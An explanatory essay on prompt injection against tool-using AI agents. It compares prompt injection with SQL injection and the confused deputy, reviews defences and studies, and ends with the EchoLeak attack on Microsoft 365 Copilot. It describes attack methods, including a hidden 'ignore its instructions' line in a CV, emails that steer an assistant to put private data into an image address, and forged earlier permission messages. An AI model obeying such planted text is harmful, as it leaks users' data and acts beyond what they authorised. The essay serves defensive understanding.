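# Why AI agents with tools have a wider attack surface than ordinary software

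## What an agent is and how its surroundings come to steer it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, chooses actions as well as words. The program gives the model a set of tools, which are functions for jobs such as searching the web, reading a mailbox, running a command or sending a message. The model names a tool, and the program runs it and returns the result to the model, which then names the next one. These agents now write software, operate web browsers and handle people's email, often with the same permissions as the person using them.

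Those permissions make agents attractive to attackers. Someone who can place text where an agent will read it may be able to turn the agent against its user, a technique called prompt injection. In December 2025, two months after launching its Atlas browser, OpenAI acknowledged that the browser's agent mode "expands the security threat surface" and that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). Security engineers more often use the term "attack surface" for the ways an attacker can get input into a system, get data out of it or cause damage through it. Much of an agent's attack surface is the same as any other program's, and the new part comes from how an agent chooses its next action.

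### The agent loop

"An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" is the definition that the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on, after years of avoiding the word and collecting 211 rival definitions on Twitter. (LLM is short for large language model.)

Suppose an assistant can read its user's mail and manage her calendar. One morning she asks it to answer the day's meeting requests and book the ones she can attend. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the sequence for OpenAI's programming agent Codex, and a mail assistant goes through the same steps:

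1. The program builds the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request.
2. The model takes in the context and proposes an action, here a call to the tool that fetches new mail.
3. The program executes the call.
4. The program adds the result, known as an observation, to the context, which now holds the full text of, say, three messages. Then it goes back to step 2.

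In the next rounds, the model requests Thursday's calendar, then a new entry at three o'clock, then a reply to the sender. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the user without another tool call. By then the agent has also changed the calendar and sent an email to someone else, and both actions matter more than the message.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on defending agents, put the loop into two lines. Let $T_u$ stand for the user's task, $A$ for an action and $O$ for an observation. At step $t$ the context is

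$$H_t = (T_u, A_1, \dots, A_{t-1}, O_1, \dots, O_{t-1})$$

and the next action comes from a policy $\pi$, which is simply the model regarded as a rule for turning contexts into actions:

$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

The tilde stands for a random draw. Language models usually sample their output, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

Suppose a stranger writes one of the three messages. The assistant fetches $O'_t$ instead of $O_t$, the context becomes $H'_{t+1}$, and the next action is drawn from $\pi(\cdot \mid H'_{t+1})$. The policy, the user's request and the developer's instructions are unchanged, but the stranger has changed the odds of each possible next action with only an email address and without breaking into any system. The message can also affect later actions, because the observation remains part of $H$ at every later step. Bolin explains that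 in Codex each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one, so a message that an agent reads at its second step can still affect its fortieth. Codex removes old text only when the context nears the model's size limit. It then replaces that text with a summary, which may well preserve the message's influence.

An agent's observations are supposed to change its actions. If the sender of a meeting request proposes four o'clock instead of three, the assistant should move the calendar entry. An assistant whose actions did not depend on the mail it read would be useless for handling mail. The influence becomes a problem when it goes beyond what the user's request allows, for instance when a meeting request leads the assistant to forward last month's invoices. That limit can be hard to identify. The defence by He and colleagues excludes the case of a user who tells an agent to complete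 the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit, since that user has let whoever edits the file choose the agent's actions. Researchers now also study how to distinguish proper from improper influence by experiment.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a test suite for agents, divides the context into four parts: the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own history, and observations from the environment, meaning everything outside the agent. Only the observations are untrusted. A function then combines all four parts into a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The model acts on that sequence, so the stranger's text and the user's reach it together.

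Programs do label the pieces. Codex gives messages a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) and marks tool output as such. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes tool output as text that typically re-enters the context with no explicit mark of trust, which is an overstatement, at least for Codex. Still, a label works only as far as the model has been trained to follow it. It cannot stop a tool call the way a file permission stops a program from opening a file. Chu calls the result "principal trust inversion", meaning that many agents treat text from the environment as if it ranked high, even though the environment ranks lowest among the parties an agent should heed.

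### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term prompt injection is older than most of today's agents. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted some examples on Twitter. The examples involved applications that only produced text. A developer would write a fixed instruction, such as "translate the following into French", and the program would add the user's text to the end. Goodside instructed the model to ignore the translation and write something else, and it did. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. He at first hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, but by April 2023 he thought one would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current language models.

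Early prompt injections mostly caused embarrassment. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and the public soon had it posting threats and nonsense. This kind of attack is called direct injection because the attacker writes to the application itself. In a private chat, a direct attacker can usually reach only their own session, which limits the harm to other people.

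Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) removed that limit in *Not what you've signed up for*. They described indirect prompt injection, their name for an attack in which someone with no direct access to the application puts text where the application is likely to retrieve it while serving another person. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they had built around GPT-4. Bing Chat had a sidebar that could read the web page its user had open, and text on that page could steer the model's answers even when it was invisible to the user. They also anticipated attacks on mail assistants, which an attacker can reach by sending a message, without waiting for anyone to search for anything. They warned that because such an assistant both reads and sends mail, a message could spread from one mailbox to the next like a computer worm. Their demonstrations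 showed that the attacks were possible on the systems of early 2023, but were not meant to measure how often they would work.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* gives a later definition for the general public that covers only the indirect kind, in which someone other than the user or the AI misleads the model by getting instructions into the conversation. This narrower definition makes sense for agents. The user of a mail assistant has no reason to attack her own mailbox, but people who do have a reason can send her email.

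### What counts as an attack surface

The idea of measuring an attack surface came from Microsoft's need to tell whether a new release of Windows was more secure than the last. A count of known bugs misses the bugs that nobody has found yet. In 2003, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed counting opportunities for attack instead, along three dimensions: the processes and data that an attacker could take over or use, the channels through which the attacker can reach them, and the access rights that go with them. Its worked example gave weights to 20 features of Windows, such as open network sockets and guest accounts, and added them up. The totals mean little by themselves but are useful for comparing two versions of a system, or one system with a feature on and off. Switching on the web server raised the score of Windows NT 4.0 greatly and that of Windows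 Server 2003 only slightly.

A later formal version of the measure defines the attack surface as a system's entry and exit points, its channels, and its untrusted data items. An untrusted data item is something stored, such as a file or a database record, that an outsider can use to indirectly send data into the system or receive data from it. Each of these counts for more if an attacker could do more damage with it, and for less if doing so would take more effort. Usage has since drifted, and Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues found in *Attack Surface Definitions* that professionals mean different things by the phrase. The formal definition suits agents well because one can apply it to the same assistant before and after it gets a tool.

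The first example is a restaurant's online booking form with three fields, for name, date and number of guests. The second is the mail assistant, which we build up from a plain chatbot.

| | Booking form | Chatbot without tools | Assistant that can read mail | Assistant that can also send mail and edit the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply input | Anyone, through three fields | The user | The user, and anyone who can write to her | The same people |
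| Stored data that outsiders can write | Rows in the bookings table | None | Every message and attachment in the mailbox | The mailbox, and invitations in the calendar |
| Where output can go | A confirmation page and one email | The user's screen | The user's screen | Any email address, and other people's calendars |
| What a successful attacker gets | False bookings, or more if the code has a flaw | Misleading text | Misleading text about private mail | Private mail in a stranger's hands, and messages in the user's name |

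The chatbot has the smallest attack surface of the four. Chu points out that it takes one input and gives one output, so filters at those two places cover it. If someone misleads the model, it produces only text, and a person has to believe that text before anything else happens. This can still do harm, because people trust fluent answers.

An agent's first reading tool changes who can supply its input. The developer of the booking form can list its few entry points and write a check for each, requiring the date to be a date and the number of guests to be a whole number from one to twelve. Nobody can make such a list for an agent that reads widely. OpenAI wrote that its browser agent may meet untrusted instructions across an "effectively unbounded surface area", including emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages.

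Writing the check is harder than drawing up the list. Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability as the difference between what a system does and what its makers intended. They give the example of a piece of Internet Explorer that mishandled any embedded object longer than 512 bytes. The intended behaviour there can be stated in one line, so a programmer can enforce it. For the mail assistant, the intended behaviour is something like "do with these messages what the user would want". No rule about the form of an incoming message captures that, because a request for a document can look the same whether it comes from a colleague who needs it or from a thief.

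Their description of worms and viruses also fits attacks on AI agents well. Worms and viruses send a program inside a carrier, such as an email, use other software to extract it, and get an interpreter to run it. Turning off macros in office documents defends against them by removing an interpreter. In a mail assistant, the language model is the interpreter, and the programs it runs are sentences. Greshake and colleagues similarly compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. But a mail assistant can't be defended by removing the interpreter, because it has to interpret sentences to read mail.

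An attacker has more to gain once an assistant has a tool that can act. Before that, a successful injection affects only what appears on the user's own screen. If the assistant can send mail, an injection can make it write to any address with the user's permissions. A competent programmer can write a booking form with no flaws to exploit, so that even a determined attacker can do no more than make a false reservation. To attack the mail assistant, however, someone has to write a persuasive email, and if it fails they can try a different one.

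### Sources and sinks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from security engineering to describe the combination of reading and acting in agents. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the mail assistant, the inbox is a source and the tool that sends mail is a sink. Lecture slides from UT Austin list more examples for programming agents. The sources include pull requests (proposed changes to a code base), web pages and stale files, and the sinks include the command line, the file system and the network.

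Analysts of ordinary software also speak of sources and sinks, but there the code fixes which source leads to which sink. For example, the name from a booking form goes into one column of one table. In an agent, the model determines the route at run time, so any source may lead to any sink. An assistant with three reading tools and two acting tools has up to six such routes, and a fourth reading tool raises the maximum to eight. Adding a harmless-looking tool for reading shared documents therefore also adds a new way to reach the tool that sends mail.

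Some tools, such as those that fetch web pages, both bring in strangers' text and send information out. Each request reveals the requested address to the site's owner. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes how Ayush Paul used this in July 2026 to get a user's name, home city and employer out of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic had already restricted which addresses the tool could visit, and has since closed the gap that Paul found.

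An attacker can sometimes misuse an agent through only the tools its task already requires. Attacks on control flow change which actions the agent takes or their order, while attacks on data flow change the values those actions use. If a user asks an assistant only for a summary and it sends an email, the control flow has changed, and removing the sending tool would have prevented the attack. If she asks it to send replies and one goes to the wrong address, only a value has changed. The second kind is harder to defend against because the assistant needs the sending tool to do the task.

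Shrinking the attack surface still helps. Howard and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, under which each party gets only the rights it needs. OpenAI similarly advises users to give an agent access only to the data its task requires, and to ask for specific things instead of telling it to go through their mail and take whatever action is needed. A mail assistant that can draft messages but not send them loses its most dangerous sink, though the user then has to click to send each message.

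How often a stranger's text succeeds in steering an agent depends heavily on the channel it comes through. Zhao and colleagues ran 169 attack cases against OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines, using each of five recent models in turn. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted content affected what the agent did and the attacker's goal came about. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% across the models. All 15 attacks through group chat messages succeeded with every model. The most resistant model failed in 18 cases overall, so only about three of its failures can have come from emails, documents, web pages and code repositories combined.

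One of the five models, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood a much longer test by email while running in the same agent. In a public contest that Willison reported in June 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed. Irarrázaval had given the assistant explicit rules about what never to do in response to an email, which explains some of the difference in results. Labelling may also explain some of it, because some software passes a group-chat message to the model in a role that carries instructions, as if the user had written it.

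Newer models do better still on fixed tests. In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs attacked Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code 720 times across 72 scenarios, and every attempt failed. The agent was running in its "auto mode", where a second check screens its actions. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way through the same mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The agent downloaded some files, and their presence changed what its own ordinary code did when it ran. The attack gave the model no planted instruction to follow, so training it to ignore strangers' orders would not have helped.

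## Why the fix for SQL injection does not work for language models

Programmers have known for decades how to prevent SQL injection, the attack prompt injection is named after. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the same fix does not work for prompt injection. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, wrote that many people experienced in web security treat the two attacks as versions of one problem. He called the comparison dangerous because someone who expects an equivalent fix may build a system that is safe only if that fix exists.

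### How a parameterised query ends SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs give commands to a database. Suppose the restaurant with the online booking form lets its staff look up a guest's table by name, and the program builds each command by pasting the name between quotation marks:

```sql
SELECT table_number FROM bookings WHERE guest = 'Garcia'
```

This works until Mr O'Brien arrives:

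```sql
SELECT table_number FROM bookings WHERE guest = 'O'Brien'
```

The database treats the apostrophe in Mr O'Brien's name as the closing quotation mark. It reads the guest's name as "O" and parses the rest as SQL. "Brien" isn't valid SQL there, so the lookup fails with an error. An attacker deliberately enters text that is valid SQL and, as David C notes, may be able to extract or change the entire database.

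A parameterised query leaves a gap where the name will go:

```sql
SELECT table_number FROM bookings WHERE guest = ?
```

The database first parses this command and fixes its structure as a comparison between one column of one table and one value. Only then does it receive the name, through a separate call, and it compares the name with the stored ones as plain characters, without parsing it. The lookup therefore works for Mr O'Brien, and if an attacker types SQL into the field, the database searches for a guest with that name and finds none.

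The programmer doesn't have to recognise an attack, or even anticipate it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, draw this lesson from several older flaws in which one channel carried both commands and data. They argue that fixing the structure of the query, rather than getting better at detecting malicious queries, solved SQL injection. However, GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) points out that some parts of an SQL query can't be parameters. For one of these, the table name, the programmer can still check the input against a short list of permitted names.

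### The CV with hidden text

David C's example of prompt injection is a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs. The program puts the instruction and a candidate's CV into one prompt. One candidate adds a line, invisible to a human reader, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate's data has worked as a command, much as O'Brien's surname nearly did.

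The recruiter's programmer would like to do what the restaurant's did, and have the model settle what the task is before it sees the CV. But a language model has no separate parsing step. It computes one thing, the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

David C writes that in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". The instruction might be tokens 1 to 40 and the CV tokens 41 to 900, and the model predicts the next token by applying the same function to all 900.

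Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, follow the two texts through the network. The network first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, from a single lookup table, so the word "approve" gets the same numbers in the recruiter's instruction as in the CV. They compared developers' published instructions with 50,000 user messages and found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the instructions also occurred in the messages, depending on which of three models' vocabularies they used.

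The later layers combine information from different positions through a mechanism called attention. At the position where the model is about to choose its next token, attention computes a weighted sum, which one can split by source:

$$\tilde h = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_j W h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_j W h_j$$

Here $T$ and $U$ are the sets of trusted and untrusted positions, $h_j$ is the network's current representation of the token at position $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight on position $j$. Setting every weight in the second sum to zero would keep out the hidden line, but it would also stop the model from reading the CV.

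The model can often identify the CV by its position, style or label, and it can be trained to be less likely to follow requests found there. Both abilities depend on the same learned weights as everything else the model does. The database, by contrast, is protected from the guest's name because it parses the query before it handles the name, and this protection holds for every name, including ones nobody has tried.

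### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a flaw named in 1988. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a statistics file. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

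The compiler was a deputy acting on two authorities, its own and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Preventing the compiler from writing to any file in that directory would block people who have a legitimate reason to write there, and checking for the name of the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler specify which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

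Hardy's preferred fix is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler holds one for its statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user who has no right to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler. A set of UT Austin lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, shows how to do this on a modern system. The program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with its own, limited rights and passes the open file to the compiler.

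The repair works because separate pieces of the compiler's code write the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right authority to each. A mail assistant has no such division, because it uses the same permission to send the replies its user wants and a message an attacker wants. The model decides when to use that permission by reading a context that contains both people's words. Even if the assistant held a capability for sending mail, the model would still make that decision from the same context.

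This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that a classic confused deputy can be fixed, but that developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusing a language model. He recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is simple but restrictive. A mail assistant that has read a stranger's meeting request could do only what the stranger could, so it couldn't add the meeting to the calendar. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. Other researchers enforce limits on an agent's actions outside the model.

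### Counting the possible inputs

A date field of eight digits can hold $10^8$ different strings. Only 3,652,059 of them are real dates between the years 1 and 9999, and a few lines of code can accept those and reject the rest. A restaurant that takes bookings up to 90 days ahead can reject all but 90 dates, few enough for a programmer to test every one in a morning.

A message of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has

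$$(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}$$

possible values. The three vocabularies that Pant and colleagues examined run from about 32,000 tokens to about 152,000, which would put the exponent between roughly 4,500 and 5,200. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish. But if only one in $10^{4000}$ made sense, $10^{1000}$ would remain, far too many for anyone to test more than a vanishing fraction.

The number of possible inputs is only part of the difficulty. A restaurant's booking form may have a box for special requests that also accepts more strings than anyone could check, but the box is harmless as long as the program only stores the text and shows it to the kitchen. An agent acts on what the text means, and no grammar separates the harmful messages from the rest.

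*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, recommends rejecting any input that fails explicit criteria. It concedes, however, that a valid input can still carry an attacker's instructions. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

Sometimes a prompt injection can't be identified from its text alone. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that someone had already authorised the user's assistant to reply. In the other, the sender only said that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's prompt injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at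 telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Like any filter that inspects only incoming mail, the detectors had no access to what the user had authorised, so they could not check whether the claim was true.

| | Booking form with a database | Agent that reads mail |
|---|---|---|
| Where input enters | A few fields that the programmer chose | Any message, attachment or page that the agent reads |
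| Whether a program can validate it | Yes for dates and numbers; free text needs no validation if the program only stores it | Its format, yes; its effect on the agent, no |
| Whether behaviour is repeatable | The same input and stored data give the same result, so one test settles a case | The same input can lead to different actions, and a small change of wording can change the action |
| Whether a patch can remove the flaw at its root | Yes, with a parameterised query | Not in current models; training and labels lower the success rate |
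| What bounds the damage | The fixed commands in the code or, if an injection succeeds, the rights of the database account | The permissions of all the agent's tools together |

The last row shows the smallest difference. A successful SQL injection can be as destructive as a hijacked agent, and least privilege limits the damage in both cases.

Repeatability matters for repairs as well as for tests. When the lookup fails for O'Brien, the programmer can reproduce the error, change the code and confirm that the error has gone. An agent can respond differently to the same attack, so resisting it once does not show that the agent will resist it again. Developers can reduce this variation by making the model always pick its most probable token, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a model without randomness can still take a prohibited action when an attacker changes the input.

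### Marking data and ranking instructions

Engineers have tried to give models the boundary they lack, with some success. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tested a family of methods that label untrusted text inside the prompt. They made 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to ignore the task and answer with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model returned the keyword and nothing else.

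Hines and colleagues first put special symbols before and after the document and told the model to obey nothing in between. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo by about half, but they advise against the method because an attacker who knows the symbols can include them in the document. Next they marked the whole text by replacing every space with a special character, which lowered the rate on summaries from about 50% to 3.1%. Encoding the entire document in base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits, lowered the rate to zero on summaries and 1.8% on questions about a document, but GPT-3.5-Turbo then performed these tasks worse.

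These results come from 2023 models tested against one simple kind of attack, and they don't explain why marking works. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to the marks breaking up the attacker's words into unfamiliar tokens, which makes the model less likely to react to them. That is useful, but it doesn't separate instructions from data the way a parameterised query does.

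Hines and colleagues compare the problem to one in the telephone network, which once sent its control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Giving the tones their own frequencies prevented accidental interference but did not stop hobbyists from imitating them to make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies solved that by moving the control signals to a separate channel, but Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do the same for current language models.

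Another approach trains the model to rank instructions by source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI does this, with system messages first, then those of the developer, the user and finally the tools. Their rule starts with the set of all possible responses and narrows it one rank at a time. If $B_{i-1}$ is the set still allowed after the higher ranks, and $C_i$ is the set that the next rank's instructions would accept, then

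$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The assistant should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it is compatible with all higher-ranked ones. Taken literally, this rule has a gap that matters for agents. If a user asks for a summary of her mail and one message asks the assistant to forward a copy as well, the two requests are compatible, so the assistant would follow both unless a higher-ranked instruction prohibited the forwarding.

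Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts between instructions of different ranks while a second model kept inventing new attacks against it. The share of attacks the model resisted on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, a fixed set of attacks on agents, rose from 44% to 100%. They then paid 127 people to attack it on the training tasks and let them refine each attempt based on the result of the last. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained model, and 7.1% when a second check screened the trained model's answers. The training helped a great deal, but the perfect score on the fixed test did not mean that the model enforced the ranking against people who could adapt.

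Other defences have shown the same gap, and it is often much wider. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks tailored to 12 published defences. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, in programming tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had been an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time ($1 - 0.953^{100} \approx 0.99$), so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. Newer agents have withstood hundreds or thousands of attempts in the tests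 described earlier. That may be good enough for many uses, but it is a measured rate that a cleverer attacker can change, whereas a correctly parameterised query prevents a guest's name from running as a command by design.

### Why SQL injection outlived its fix

The classic flaws have been fixed less completely than the comparison suggests. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites. Yet MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before. Both can be true, since MITRE ranks weaknesses across all kinds of software and doesn't count affected websites, but SQL injection is clearly still a problem.

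The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) and the FBI complained in an alert to software makers that companies were still shipping products with SQL injection flaws, even though effective remedies had existed for two decades. An attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, prompted the alert. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws*, a criminal gang used an SQL injection flaw in the program to take data from thousands of corporate customers, and may have made as much as $100 million.

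Buffer overflows took even longer to contain. In a buffer overflow, data too long for its allotted memory spills over and can run as code. Pant and colleagues count roughly three decades from the problem's discovery to a mature set of defences. One defence, the nearest equivalent of a parameterised query, was a hardware feature that stops the processor from running data as code. Attackers got around it by stringing together pieces of code already in memory.

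A fix at the root doesn't end a class of attacks by itself, because every programmer still has to apply it. But it does make software makers responsible for leaving the flaw in, which is why the two US agencies could tell them after MOVEit that they should have known better. A company whose mail assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email can limit the assistant's permissions, but there is no established fix that it failed to apply.

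### Whether the limit is permanent

David C thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, but elsewhere in the same post he says the risk can't be mitigated. The cautious wording is more accurate. The architecture of current models has no enforced boundary between instructions and data, but the claim that nobody will ever build one that works is a prediction.

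Pant and colleagues try to turn the forecast into a theorem. They consider models that process trusted and untrusted text together, have no built-in enforcement of where text came from, and choose their tool calls in that same computation. Of such a model they ask that two messages with the same meaning always lead to the same decision about whether to refuse or to call a tool:

$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; D(s, u) = D(s, u')$$

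where $s$ is the trusted instruction, $u$ and $u'$ are untrusted texts that differ only in how someone has worded or encoded them, and $D$ is the decision. Developers can train and test a model on finitely many versions of a message, and there are infinitely many, so good behaviour on the tested versions can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

That much is sound. But Pant and colleagues go on to conclude that the requirement must fail for some pair of messages, which doesn't follow, since a model may also behave correctly on versions nobody has tested. The requirement is also odd, because a model that obeyed every planted request, however worded, would meet it. In their own small experiment, two open models refused all five injection attempts.

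The claim that training alone gives no guarantee still holds. Narisetty and colleagues defend it and distinguish it from the stronger claim that defences based on training always fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* predicts that persistent attackers will always evade separation that depends on the model, but labels this a conjecture.

The theorem also doesn't cover models with other designs, such as those that use separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, or those that block attention between the two where it affects control. *ASIDE* (2025) goes partway toward such a design. It gives every token two embeddings, one for instructions and another, rotated by 90 degrees, for data. The program that assembles the prompt chooses which to use, so an attacker can't switch the embedding by typing something. In several families of open models, this method separated instructions from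 data much more strongly and made direct and indirect injections less successful, without any safety training.

*ASIDE* does not fully provide the separation that Pant and colleagues' result calls for, although they cite it as doing so. The rotation gives the network a label that nobody can forge, but the layers above it still have to learn to treat text according to that label, and attention still mixes the two kinds of text. The method also covers only single exchanges so far, where it is clear which text is the instruction. An agent works through many steps, and sometimes it should follow instructions it finds on the way, such as the documentation for a service it has to use. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists related proposals, including blocks of text that the model can read but not execute, as research directions, not finished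 defences.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect an agent, because an attacker can mislead it without giving it instructions. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, planted false clues in hacking exercises for AI agents. Some clues contained no commands, only misleading evidence such as a fake result. Agents that still solved an exercise typically needed about 20 more steps, and others followed decoys or submitted a wrong answer. Golinelli and colleagues suggest that, outside such exercises, a forged log entry that records a fault as already fixed could lead an agent to end its investigation, even if the entry contains no instruction to stop.

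Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a more general argument. An agent receives an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should grant the request if this is true and refuse if an attacker made it up. If the agent can't verify the claim, it has the same information in both cases and must grant the request with the same probability $p$ in each. The attack then succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent wrongly blocks the honest request with probability $1 - p$. The two add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, and it would apply equally to a person handling the same request.

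One test of the idea used a mail assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for summaries. A second model wrote emails to get the assistant to send something anyway, and revised them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Most often, it succeeded by inventing an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission.

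An agent can escape the trade-off by checking, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their proof doesn't show how often checking will be impossible. If the user digitally signed her messages, the agent could detect the invented one because it would lack her signature. An email warning that an important client is about to leave is harder to check, though the agent could stop and ask the user, who may know whether it is true.

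## Mail assistants that read an attacker's message

In 2025 researchers got private data out of two widely used AI assistants by sending their users an email. The attacks worked when the user asked the assistant an ordinary question, even if the user hadn't opened the email or clicked on anything. One attack, EchoLeak, worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, and the other on ChatGPT's deep research mode.

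### EchoLeak

Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the startup Aim Security, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. They found the flaw, called EchoLeak, in January 2025. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the organisation's data and adds what it finds to the model's context. According to Aim's researcher Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, it can search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. An outsider can't ask Copilot questions but can email an employee, and the email then becomes part of what Copilot searches.

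When the employee asks for a summary of recent mail or for information about a project, Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with the genuine material. The email contains instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and put it into a web address. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the attack used an image in its answer to get the data out. The user's browser fetches the image from that web address, so the address's owner can read the data in it, while the user sees at most a broken picture.

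Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click", though the employee still has to use Copilot and the search has to retrieve the attacker's message. To make retrieval more likely, Aim wrote a long email that touched on many subjects employees ask about. The attack could take anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and the documents Copilot had retrieved.

Microsoft had anticipated parts of this attack. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections, Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved domains. Aim got past the classifier by writing the email as if for a human reader. The link remover missed a less common way of writing links, and one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request. These last two are ordinary software flaws that a programmer can correct. The new problem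 is that a stranger's email could direct a search through an employee's private data. Ravia compares this to a program with few rights borrowing those of a more privileged one, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

Microsoft first attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss called five months very long for such a repair and said the delay was partly because the problem was unfamiliar. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public register of software flaws. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the register entry, which lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

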